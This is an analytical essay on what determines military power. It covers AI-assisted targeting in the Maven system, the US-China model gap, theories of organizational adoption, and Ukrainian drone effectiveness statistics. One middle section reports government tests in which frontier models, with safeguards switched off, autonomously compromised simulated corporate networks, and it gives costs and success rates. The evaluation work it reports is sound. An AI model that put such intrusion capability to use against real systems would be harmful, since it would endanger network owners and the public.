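The best-known military use of a frontier model is in the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US armed forces. Maven combines sensor data on one screen, marks possible targets and suggests which aircraft or weapon could reach them. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. For most of its history, Maven relied on computer vision, software that recognizes objects in images. It now also uses large language models, including Claude.

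An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, said the process handled fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision. Computer vision raised that to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). The frontier model accounts for only the second increase. The first increase was proportionally larger and came from an older, narrower kind of AI, which a state could build without a leading laboratory.

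The figures come from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and other outlets have changed their meaning. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, a Ukrainian summary of an excerpt in WIRED, describes American forces as "hitting" that many targets. That can't be right, because US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day, while 5,000 a day would have come to 190,000. The official's figure must describe how many targets the system can process.

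Faster processing may still have helped. Manson said in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and were using Maven on a larger scale than ever. She added that the pace was not necessarily due to AI. Nobody has published what the same staff would have managed without AI. If Maven could supply 5,000 targets a day, aircraft, munitions or commanders' caution held the campaign to a small fraction of that, and a better model would not have raised the number of strikes.

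Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, accepts that AI increased the speed and scale of the strikes but finds that they brought no strategic success. He compares counting targets to counting the bombs dropped on Vietnam, which also measured effort and gave Washington little idea of whether it was winning. This weakens the claim that better AI wins wars, but it isn't evidence against AI in particular. A bombing campaign can hit every target and still fail because the enemy's government refuses to give in, and more drones might not have changed the outcome either.

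### Cyber operations and codebreaking

The evidence from hacking tests is more direct, because testers can compare one model with the next on the same task. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks and lets a model try to take them over from start to finish. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest network the institute had built, which had stronger security and no planted way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

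GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to hack a network, and the quickest took a little over five hours and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An FPV drone costs at least six times as much. But the conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave them a head start. An armed force would also need to put that access to use, for example by blinding a radar at the moment of an attack, which the test did not cover. The test does show how quickly the skill is improving and how little each additional attempt costs.

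The same models also help defenders. Anthropic reports that the makers of Firefox, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. A state with better models could therefore protect its own networks sooner, as well as attack those of others. It is unsettled whether attackers or defenders benefit more, and the answer probably depends on how fast a country can repair its existing systems.

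Codebreaking has had great military value, most famously when the Allies read German messages in the Second World War. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public, are withholding their methods and say that the newest American standards are unaffected. Earlier, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a newly designed signature scheme and on a simplified version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use.

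The companies told the US government before they told the public. This kind of early access makes a national lead valuable, because a government that learned of such a weakness first could exploit it or quietly protect itself. But the two companies made their discoveries separately, and they warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Both plan to move their systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. The advantage would last months against an opponent that moved as quickly, but it could last much longer against armed forces that keep old radios and computers in service for decades.

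A ranking by drone output would not reflect any of these results. Ukraine builds many times more drones than the United States but has no laboratory that could produce such results, and acquiring one would not change its rank. There is less evidence about weapons research, which matters most to the decisive-advantage argument. Hacking and mathematics happen entirely on computers, where a model can test thousands of ideas in a day. A new missile or sensor also needs materials, prototypes and trials, which could slow research down however good the model is.

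### The gap between American and Chinese models

The power America gains from a lead in models depends on the size of that lead, and estimates vary widely. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found Chinese models trailing American ones by 6% in June 2026, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting a small gap, but its figure continues the trend Bloomberg Intelligence found.

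Percentages like these can make a gap look smaller than it is. If one model answers 95% of a test's questions correctly and another answers 92%, their scores differ by about 3%, but the second model makes 60% more mistakes. In a long operation, one mistake can spoil everything that follows. As models approach a perfect score, the difference between their scores shrinks even if the difference in ability does not.

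Measuring the gap in time avoids this problem. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found that the open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute cautioned that this does not predict whether open models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in 2026.

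Other assessments fall in a similar range. Anthropic judged in May that American models were "at least several months" ahead. In August, Goujon and colleagues rated American and Chinese models as equal overall, based on both performance and how widely people use them, and expected China to have a model with Mythos's hacking abilities within months. The outlook for China had worsened by late November, when *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on the copying of American models took hold.

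A lag of four to nine months fits most of these figures, but they all describe models that outsiders can test. The weaknesses in cryptography were found with unreleased models, which no public ranking covers, so American laboratories may be further ahead than these figures suggest. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have also begun to withhold their best models, so their real position is becoming harder to judge.

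### Whether a lead would last

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts that anyone will get a decisive advantage from AI. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he says China is behind the United States "but not by years" and expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if an American one builds superintelligence. He argues that unless the advantage were decisive at once, the United States would have no more of a monopoly than it had over the atomic bomb. That monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949 and did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe.

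Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that the comparison with the atomic bomb can support either side. If Germany or Japan had built the bomb first, the Second World War would have ended differently. In the Cold War, coming second or third made much less difference. A short lead in AI would matter most to a country that was already at war, or ready to start one, while it was ahead. Aschenbrenner's scenario depends on a government being willing to use its lead before it runs out.

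Models are so valuable to their owners because they are easy to copy, but this also makes a lead in them easier to lose. A spy who steals a model's files can run the model on any suitable chips, while one who steals the plans of a drone factory still has to build the factory. Aschenbrenner himself warned in 2024 that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could steal their most important work. A laboratory can also copy a rival's model without breaking in, through distillation, in which it collects the model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them.

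Anthropic argues that distillation and access to American chips keep Chinese laboratories close, and that a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if Washington stops both. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* instead attributes the closeness to models being a commodity that many firms can supply. The favorite model among users of Cursor, a popular programming tool, changed almost every month in 2025, and Chinese models came within a few percent of the American leaders at about a tenth of the price. Anthropic's explanation, unlike the Asia Society's, implies that the gap should grow as controls tighten. The forecast of nine months suggests that it will, although nine months is below the low end of Anthropic's range. The Asia Society's evidence concerns everyday commercial work, whereas a spy agency might pay almost anything for a model that is slightly better at finding one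 particular flaw.

Critics also question how soon a lead would affect military power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, does so in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to Anthropic published in ChinAI. His research on more than ten earlier technologies found that they took decades to spread. One of them, electricity, changed armed forces mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic bases its claim that armies can field new AI in weeks on the pace of development in Ukraine, but Ding thinks observers have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there. Anthropic itself concedes that a country with slightly weaker models could gain the advantage by putting them to use faster.

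Ding also notes that forecasts keep moving. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all tasks in 2026 or 2027. Sixteen months later, the company's date for transformative AI was 2028. Ding thinks ten years or more is a better guess for when AI will affect national power, and the Council on Foreign Relations warns that superintelligence "is not a given" and that the timing of new capabilities is hard to estimate. But a forecast that slips by a year or so is weak evidence for a delay of ten, and in the 2026 hacking results abilities grew within months. Ding accepts that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development. If he is right about the decade, though, a lag of four to nine months in 2026 will have little effect on the outcome, and the supply of chips, electricity and skilled people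 will predict it better than the quality of today's models.

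## The case that organization counts more than either

Ding's doubts about how quickly AI will spread apply to drones as well as models. An armed force can have excellent software or many cheap weapons and still not know how to fight with them. Some scholars therefore give most weight to how well a force can reorganize itself around a new technology, and they don't expect factories or models to make up for failing to reorganize.

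Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, found that most theories of victory in battle credit larger numbers, better technology or "force employment", according to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016). Force employment means the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its weapons. Drone counts are a measure of numbers and frontier AI models are a form of technology, so the dispute over which factor matters most predates both drones and frontier models.

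### Money and organizational change

Long before he wrote about precise mass, Horowitz set out his adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to the theory, a state that wants to adopt a new way of fighting needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organization that can change its recruiting, training and operations to suit.

These hurdles favor different countries. Rich powers keep their lead in weapons that are expensive and have no civilian use, because few other states can copy them. A cheap weapon based on technology that companies already sell to civilians spreads quickly, so being first is worth little. Organizational change, by contrast, is often hardest for the leading powers. Armed forces resist it most when it changes what they regard as their main task or lowers the standing of their elite, such as the fighter pilots in an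 air force.

The aircraft carrier is the standard example. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, notes that the British navy invented it in 1918. But the British were the world's best at battleship warfare, and they mainly wanted aircraft to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into floating airfields. The Soviet Union later spent decades trying to master carrier warfare and failed. Prussia's rise shows that organization can be an obstacle even when cost is not. Every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move and concentrate its forces.

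FPV drones are cheap and use mostly commercial parts, so the theory implies that they will spread fast and that organization will determine who benefits. Horowitz expected air forces run by pilots to resist swarms of cheap aircraft. He expected less resistance to Maven's image analysis, which threatened nobody's career, and Maven did spread. But a low unit price doesn't remove the financial hurdle for a country that needs millions of drones, as Ukraine's idle production capacity shows.

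Organization is also hard to measure. Horowitz concedes that his argument could become circular, because it is hard to tell whether a force can adopt a technology until it has tried. He suggests that forces will be more open to change if they are younger, spend heavily on research or define their task broadly. But even age is a disputed measure. When Horowitz studied which terrorist groups took up suicide bombing, he used a group's age to estimate its flexibility, and critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, argued that size was a better measure. Scholars who disagree about how to measure flexibility in a terrorist group will struggle to measure it in the Pentagon, so organization could be a poor indicator even if it matters more than anything else.

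### Spreading a technology

Ding's argument began with economies. Ding (2024) contends in *The Innovation Fallacy* that countries gain more from spreading a technology widely than from inventing it. In the late nineteenth century, American firms put machines into almost every branch of industry, though they did not make the most sophisticated ones. By 1907 the United States had more than twice as much machine horsepower per manufacturing worker as Britain or Germany. Ding credits schools and technical institutes that trained large numbers of competent engineers, not just a small elite.

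He thought the United States was well placed in AI by this standard. It had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, while China had 29. These figures indicate who can train AI engineers, but they are a poor guide to who can make motors and batteries, where China's skills are far deeper.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies the idea to war. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, one that keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere and brings most of its benefits when people redesign other things around it. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and changed their layout, so electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing until the 1920s, though industrial dynamos had appeared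 in the 1870s. Armed forces used electricity for searchlights, telegraphs, controlling guns and submarines before anyone could have measured its overall effect.

Ding and Dafoe argue that the military advantage from a technology goes to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. Horowitz thought commercial AI might instead narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces because it would spread so easily. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying one dynamo does not electrify an army. Russia pioneered electronic jamming in battle in 1904, but its forces could not exploit the technology fully. The country generated little electricity, and its output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

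Ding's theory therefore only partly supports the view that organization is all that matters. It leaves a large role for industry, but it emphasizes the breadth of skills and suppliers, which a count of one product does not measure. A country could build millions of hand-flown drones from imported parts and have little of the industrial base he describes.

### How armies use what they have

Biddle (2006) goes furthest in discounting equipment, observing in *Military Power* that the standard measures of military capability predict who wins no better than a coin flip. The closest forecast of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War was more than twice the actual figure, most were over ten times too high, and some official projections were wrong by a factor of more than 200.

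Biddle argues that by 1914, firepower had become so lethal that troops who moved in the open in large groups could expect to die, and that later weapons only extended the range at which this was true. Armies that coped used what he calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, hide and use cover, and small units move on their own initiative while others suppress the enemy with fire. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together, and commanders hold reserves and defend in depth. This reduces the damage new weapons do, but many states can't manage it and suffer the weapons' full effect. Biddle therefore considers economic and industrial strength a poor guide to military power.

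Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's easy victory over Iraq to better technology. Biddle treats Iraq as an example of a well-equipped army that handled its forces badly. The explanations overlap, because in Biddle's theory better weapons do the most damage to troops who fail to protect themselves. A review of his book, also titled *Military Power* (2005), attributes to him the milder and more defensible claim that force employment matters as much as numbers and technology.

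Biddle applied the theory to Ukraine in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023). Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half their original tanks in a year and a half, but in 1943 Germany lost 113% of the tanks it had at the start of the year, and few people called tanks obsolete then. Biddle also estimated that drone-guided Ukrainian artillery caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First.

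Biddle describes that increase as modest and in line with a long trend, but eight is more than two and a half times three. The estimate also depends on Ukraine's own figures for Russian casualties and comes from a time when artillery did most of the killing. By June 2026 drones did most of it, according to Small Wars Journal's *How the United States is Learning from Drone Warfare in Ukraine* (2026). Biddle's theory covers only land warfare, so it doesn't apply to a naval war over Taiwan or to long-range drone attacks on cities.

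Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, compare drones to medieval cavalry, which they think dominated because the states that followed Rome could no longer pay and drill large bodies of infantry. When the Swiss cantons rebuilt disciplined infantry, their pikemen beat mounted knights with tactics much like those of ancient Macedonia. Salinas and LeVay argue that drones flourish in Ukraine because Russia failed to combine tanks, infantry and aircraft in 2022 and settled into a static war, which lets drone crews work from fixed positions. In their view, an army that kept moving would drive those crews out.

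In 2025 the same two writers had described drones as the forefront of a military revolution, so they did not start out as skeptics. But they acknowledge that no two large forces have yet fought a battle of maneuver with drones on both sides, which leaves their central claim untested. The claim is also hard to refute, since anyone can blame poor maneuver whenever drones stop an army. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, takes the opposite view in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2026). He argues that the changes in Ukraine are a true revolution that will shape wars between more sophisticated forces, and he points to the trouble Iran's drones caused American and Gulf forces.

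### Eight barriers in the US armed forces

Steckler gives the most detailed account of what organizational change involves. Drawing on his own Army service and on interviews with officials, companies and Ukrainian soldiers, he identified eight barriers to widespread use of autonomous drones by the American armed forces. He also considered how a total war with a rival such as China would affect each one.

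| Barrier | What slows adoption | Likely effect of a war with a peer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry enough sensors and computing power | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | Officers prefer the systems they built their careers on | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
| Bureaucracy | Buying rules built up over decades | Much faster decisions |
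| Politics | Congress protects old programs and the jobs they provide | Among the first barriers to fall |
| Industry | Few factories, expensive labor, foreign parts | More output, but missing parts stay missing |
| Testing | Trials that can last years | Shorter trials, with a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | New doctrine, training, supply and radio frequencies | Still slow and complex |
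| Oversight | Commanders must approve the use of force | Some steps speed up, but human approval remains |

Several of these barriers have little to do with technology. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis, one captain put off installing an AI software update because he wasn't sure about using the system in combat. The Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

Steckler's fullest example is the Army's attempt to pair drones with Apache attack helicopters. It began well in Iraq in 2006, when a unit called Task Force ODIN teamed the two and kept changing its methods and equipment as it learned. The colonel commanding the aviation brigade said the mission success rate rose from 80% for aircraft working alone to as much as 95% for the teams.

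In 2014 the Army began putting Apache helicopters and RQ-7 Shadow drones under one command because it was retiring an old scout helicopter and needed something to fill the gap. It picked the Shadow because soldiers already knew it and the maker had designed it to work with the Apache. The drones were meant to find and mark targets for helicopter crews, and one officer spoke of giving their operators "a gun pilot mentality".

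The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Apache crews were already busy and had little attention to spare for a drone their cockpits didn't properly support. Infantry brigades had valued the same aircraft for surveillance, but a former operator said aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed.

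Even so, the program lasted until 2025 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Officers who reported success were promoted, and people in lower ranks had few ways to report failure. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the idea in 2024, months after announcing the program's end.

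The Shadow's age was part of the problem. But the Army had also just put a new machine in an old machine's place, as early factory owners did with electric motors. Owning so many drones didn't help. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation center rejected calls for more investment in drones, saying, "We've got more unmanned systems than anybody else does in the world." He may have been right about the number, which is a good reason to distrust simple counts.

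Steckler thinks a major war would break down much of this resistance. Washington set up the War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor. But the country had already spent two years preparing before it entered the war, and haste still caused losses. The B-29 bomber went into production before testing was complete, and engine trouble destroyed more of them than the enemy did. Ukraine's experience with the F-16 shows that training and integration take time even for a country fighting for survival. The United States agreed to the transfer in May 2023, the first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently.

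Steckler concludes that what American forces have built and practiced with before a war will matter far more than what they improvise during it. Whether this holds depends on how long the war lasts. Ukraine had years to rebuild its forces around drones because it survived the first months, but a country defending an island against a landing might have only weeks.

### German aircraft production in 1944

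The German air force of the Second World War is a well-known example of why output is a poor measure of power. German factories built more aircraft in 1944 than in any other year of the war, yet the Luftwaffe lost control of the skies over Germany that year. Allied bombers had wrecked the plants that made its fuel. With less fuel, flying schools gave trainees fewer hours in the air, and many of the new pilots died soon after they reached their units, which increased the demand for replacements. Some of the growth in output also came from switching production from bombers to single-engine fighters, which take less labor and material.

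Comparing the two sides' output would have worked better. At the height of the war, Allied factories made more than 3.5 times as many aircraft and tanks as the Axis powers, according to Foreign Affairs (2023). Output therefore correctly indicated which side was stronger, but it was a misleading guide to how Germany's own strength was changing. Germany's failure was also not purely organizational. Fuel is a material resource, and the Allies could send so many bombers against the fuel plants partly because they had built so many.

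Like the German fighters, drones need things that a production count leaves out. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, and one analyst estimated that at least 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting. If Russia killed experienced crews faster than Ukraine could train new ones, extra drones would add less and less.

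In other ways the comparison is too pessimistic. A German pilot often died with his aircraft, whereas an FPV pilot sits some distance from the target and can lose hundreds of drones while improving. Three months is also much less time than it takes to train a competent fighter pilot, and better onboard autonomy, though still limited, could shorten the training further. Drones run on batteries that soldiers can charge from any generator, so an enemy can't ground them by bombing a few fuel plants. An FPV drone is closer to an artillery shell than to a fighter. A shortage of crews or batteries can still keep it from being used, but an army can turn output into attacks with far less preparation than an air force needs.

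### How cheap drones can change an army

In Ukraine, drones partly came before the flexible organization that adoption-capacity theory treats as a prerequisite for using a new weapon. Small drones began as improvised substitutes for artillery and airpower, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*. Defense analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that senior Ukrainian officers at first resisted FPV drones, and later those guided by fiber-optic cable, because they looked too low-tech. Demand from the front overcame their doubts. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024, after its industry had begun to mass-produce them.

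Low prices made this kind of learning affordable, which it could not be with expensive jets. Before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and now it takes as little as two weeks. Steckler attributes the change partly to the war's urgency and partly to having so many cheap options that the army can drop a failure at little cost. One soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." A thousand $400 drones wasted on experiments cost $400,000, less than a seventh of the price of one Patriot missile.

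An abundance of drones doesn't explain the change by itself, however. The US Army had thousands of drones in 2016 and adapted very little, although its drones were too expensive to waste and it faced no threat to the country's survival. Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that scarcity forces armies to make more lethal choices than well-funded Western procurement does. This fits the start of Ukraine's drone program, when the shortage of shells gave commanders a reason to try something new and the supply of cheap drones let them keep trying until it worked.

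Russia's response to interceptor drones shows how production and adaptation reinforce each other. Ryan's *The Adaptation Battle Intensifies* reports that soon after Ukraine introduced the interceptors, Russia developed drones that could detect and dodge them, and that its superior industrial capacity let it make the change on a large scale. The same change to a few dozen drones would have mattered little. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that factories must be able to change their products quickly as well as make them in bulk. This suggests measuring how long a country takes to get an improved drone from the workshop to most of its units. That measure would reflect both industry and organization, but it would be harder to obtain than a production total, and armies at war have good reason to keep it secret.

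## Whether production becomes battlefield effect

A finished drone is useful to an army only once a crew receives it, launches it, flies it past the enemy's defenses and damages something with it. Ukraine loses drones at each of these steps. Ministries and individual soldiers have published enough figures to roughly estimate what share of the drones it produces cause damage.

### From the factory to the crew

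The largest loss is manufacturing capacity that goes unused. Ukraine built about 3 million FPV drones in 2025, well under half of what it could have built, partly because it lacked money. Most of those drones reached the armed forces. The state procurement agency delivered 2.4 million, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025). About 200,000 drones came through DOT-Chain Defence, an online system that lets front-line brigades order directly from approved makers.

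Some of these drones probably didn't fly that year. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army drawing on 38 interviews, puts Ukraine's average use in 2025 at more than 200,000 drones a month. That comes to at least 2.4 million over the year, so up to a fifth of the 3 million FPVs may still have been in depots, in transit or under repair by year's end.

Even so, many units are short of drones. OSW reports that brigades use several hundred FPVs a month and need about 2,500. That shortage is hard to reconcile with the national total, since three million a year would give 100 brigades 2,500 each a month. OSW's estimate may predate the deliveries, but uneven distribution probably explains part of the shortage. Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, told Euromaidan Press that it used 37,054 FPVs in January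 2026. prm.ua's *Over the course of the year, unmanned systems struck 350,000 enemy targets* (2026) reports that his group began with 12 units in June 2025. If it was still about that size in January, its units used an average of about 3,000 each that month.

Ukraine deliberately favors successful crews by awarding points for each confirmed hit, which soldiers can spend on drones and other equipment, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026). The results suggest this works. Brovdi's units hit about 9,400 Russian soldiers in January, roughly a third of the 29,572 listed for all Ukrainian drones that month in ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). If the armed forces were still using about 200,000 drones a month, his units used about a fifth of them.

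### From takeoff to impact

One crew kept an unusually detailed record of what happened next. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months as a volunteer on an FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, found that about a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them from taking off. Of those that flew, 43% hit the intended target and exploded. Applied to 1,000 drones delivered to a crew, his percentages give this result:

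| What happened | Drones |
|---|---|
| Could not take off because of a fault | 250 |
| Lost to Russian jamming | 232 |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming or another drone's signal | 45 |
| Reached the target but did not explode | 75 |
| Missed, crashed or failed in some other way | 75 |
| Hit the target and exploded | 323 |

The figure in the first row is slightly too high, because crews repaired some faulty drones with a software update. The table also leaves out missions that the team turned down because of weather, technical trouble or jamming. If those are included, only 20 to 30% of missions succeeded. Few of the drones had night vision, and it is dark for 14 hours a day in a Ukrainian winter. A drone grounded by fog can fly the next morning, but the target may have moved by then.

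Jajcay's figures come from a single team in one of the hardest sectors of the front, but other reported figures are similar. An officer of the 92nd Brigade said that about half of drones crash before reaching the target and that a success rate of 30 to 35% is normal (112.ua, *Half of Ukrainian drones do not reach their target*). Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Ukrainian sources usually give success rates of 20 to 50%, with large differences between units and sectors.

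Some widely quoted figures can't apply to the same set of drones. OSW cites one estimate that Ukrainian drones had become 70% accurate by 2024 and another that jamming stopped up to 75% of both sides' drones that year. If jammers stopped three quarters of them, at most a quarter could have hit a target. The 70% may refer only to drones that kept their signal until the end of their flight.

National figures offer a rough check. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results*, counted 819,737 video-confirmed hits in 2025. Molloy's monthly figure implies that 2.4 million drones were used that year, which works out to about one hit for every three drones. The true rate for FPVs is probably lower, because some of the hits came from reusable bombers, which can attack many times before they are lost.

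### What 1,000 drones destroy

A hit doesn't always destroy the target. The relation between launches and results is a simple product:

targets destroyed = drones launched × share that hit × share of hits that destroy the target

At Jajcay's hit rate of 43%, 1,000 launches would produce 430 hits. If 30% of those hits destroyed their targets, the total would be 129 targets.

The last factor in the product, the share of strikes that destroy their target, is the least certain. OSW writes that 60 to 80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets, but doesn't make clear whether a "strike" is a launch or a hit. If it is a hit, 1,000 launches destroy between 86 and 172 targets. If it is a launch, they destroy between 200 and 400. The lower range is more believable for armored vehicles, which often survive several drones and are fitted with metal screens by their crews, and the higher range is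 more believable for soldiers in the open.

In the same passage, OSW cites *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a RUSI report by Watling and Reynolds. They visited five brigades and several assault units in November 2024 and January 2025, and they describe the report as field notes, not an academic study. The evidence therefore shows that most drones fail, but it isn't precise enough to establish the failure rate to within ten percentage points.

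Because the three numbers multiply, raising the hit rate by 50% has the same effect as building 50% more drones. Jajcay's team lost 31% of its sorties to Russian jamming. If those sorties had instead succeeded as often as the rest, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to 62%, the equivalent of 45% more drones. Fiber-optic drones can't be jammed because they take their commands through a thin cable, and onboard guidance may offer similar protection over the last stretch of the flight. But a fiber-optic drone with 10 kilometers of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model, so at those average rates the same money would have bought fewer hits. Where jammers run all the time, fiber-optic drones get more hits for the money, because radio drones hit almost nothing.

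Jajcay also objects to counting hits because mortars or munitions dropped from reusable drones had already struck most of his team's targets. Fewer than one mission in ten achieved something that only an FPV could do. An FPV sortie cost about $500 and took 15 minutes, while a mortar shell cost under $100 and a good crew could fire it within five minutes. He remembers no target beyond mortar range. He advises NATO armies to buy mortars first, but this assumes a plentiful supply of shells, which Ukraine lacked.

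### The claim that FPVs cause over 60% of Russian losses

The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine credits FPV drones with over 60% of Russian losses in 2025. It doesn't define "losses", which could mean soldiers, equipment or both. Most other estimates cover drones of every kind, and they measure different things. The highest comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defense minister, who put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95% (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

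| Share | What it is a share of | Which drones | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60% | Russian losses, undefined | FPV only | National Security and Defense Council |
| 60–70% | Russian equipment damaged or destroyed | Small tactical drones | Molloy |
| 70–80% | Russian soldiers killed or wounded | All | OSW |
| Over 90% | Targets hit | All | Ministry of Defence |
| 95% | Battlefield strikes | All | Fedorov, in Thomas |

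Ukraine's method of counting hits favors drones. Drone crews log video of each hit in DELTA, a military software system, and Brave1, a government body that promotes defense technology, checks it. Drones film their own attacks, but mines don't, and often nobody records what a shell hit. If a mortar wounds a soldier and an FPV drone then kills him, the drone crew has video it can use to claim the kill. Crews also have a reason to claim as many hits as possible, because they earn points they can exchange for equipment.

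The totals also look too high next to an estimate of all Russian casualties. ArmyInform lists 27,829 Russian soldiers hit by drones in the first 25 days of October 2026, or about 34,500 a month. Jack Watling's *Ukraine Straddles Diverging Fronts*, published by RUSI in November, puts Russian casualties from all causes at more than 35,000 a month. Unless the true total is much higher, shells, mines and bombs would have caused almost none of them. More likely, the drone count includes some soldiers twice, or some who were not badly hurt.

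OSW's and Molloy's estimates imply that weapons other than drones cause 20 to 30% of casualties and 30 to 40% of equipment losses. These shares understate what the other weapons contribute. OSW notes that minefields and fortifications force Russian troops into small, dispersed groups, which drones are good at hunting, and that artillery helps prevent breakthroughs by hitting supplies. If Ukraine ran out of mines, drones' share of casualties might rise even as the country's defense weakened.

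Drones of all kinds very probably cause most Russian casualties. Even Jajcay, who thinks poorly of FPVs, considers a figure of 60 to 70% broadly accurate. The share caused by FPVs alone is unknown. Brovdi's forces flew 140,677 sorties in January and used up about 41,000 drones, so the drone came back from some 99,000 sorties. Many of those flights were reconnaissance, but others were bombing runs by reusable drones, each counted only once in production figures.

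Casualties have also grown more slowly than the supply of drones. Ukraine confirmed about as many drone hits by mid-June 2026 as in all of 2025, so the monthly rate roughly doubled. The number of soldiers hit rose by only about half, from an average of 20,000 a month to 30,000. It didn't climb during 2026, and every full month from January to September was below the 35,000 that Zelensky gave for December 2025 (Kabachynskyi, *Ukraine’s Drone Strikes Hit Up to 100,000 Russian Troops in Late 2025*). Russia now sends soldiers forward a few at a time, which limits how many it can lose. Extra drones then target vehicles, shelters and other drones, which may be useful but is a smaller gain than the first million drones brought.

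### How long a design stays useful

Each side keeps lowering the other's hit rate. In 2023, FPV pilots mainly used two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz, according to Molloy, so jammers had little to cover. Pilots then spread out over frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and both video and control links soon became more complex. Jamming along the front is still too sparse to cover the whole range. Russia avoided jamming in 2024 by using fiber-optic drones, which Ukraine had tried a year earlier and dropped in favor of AI guidance.

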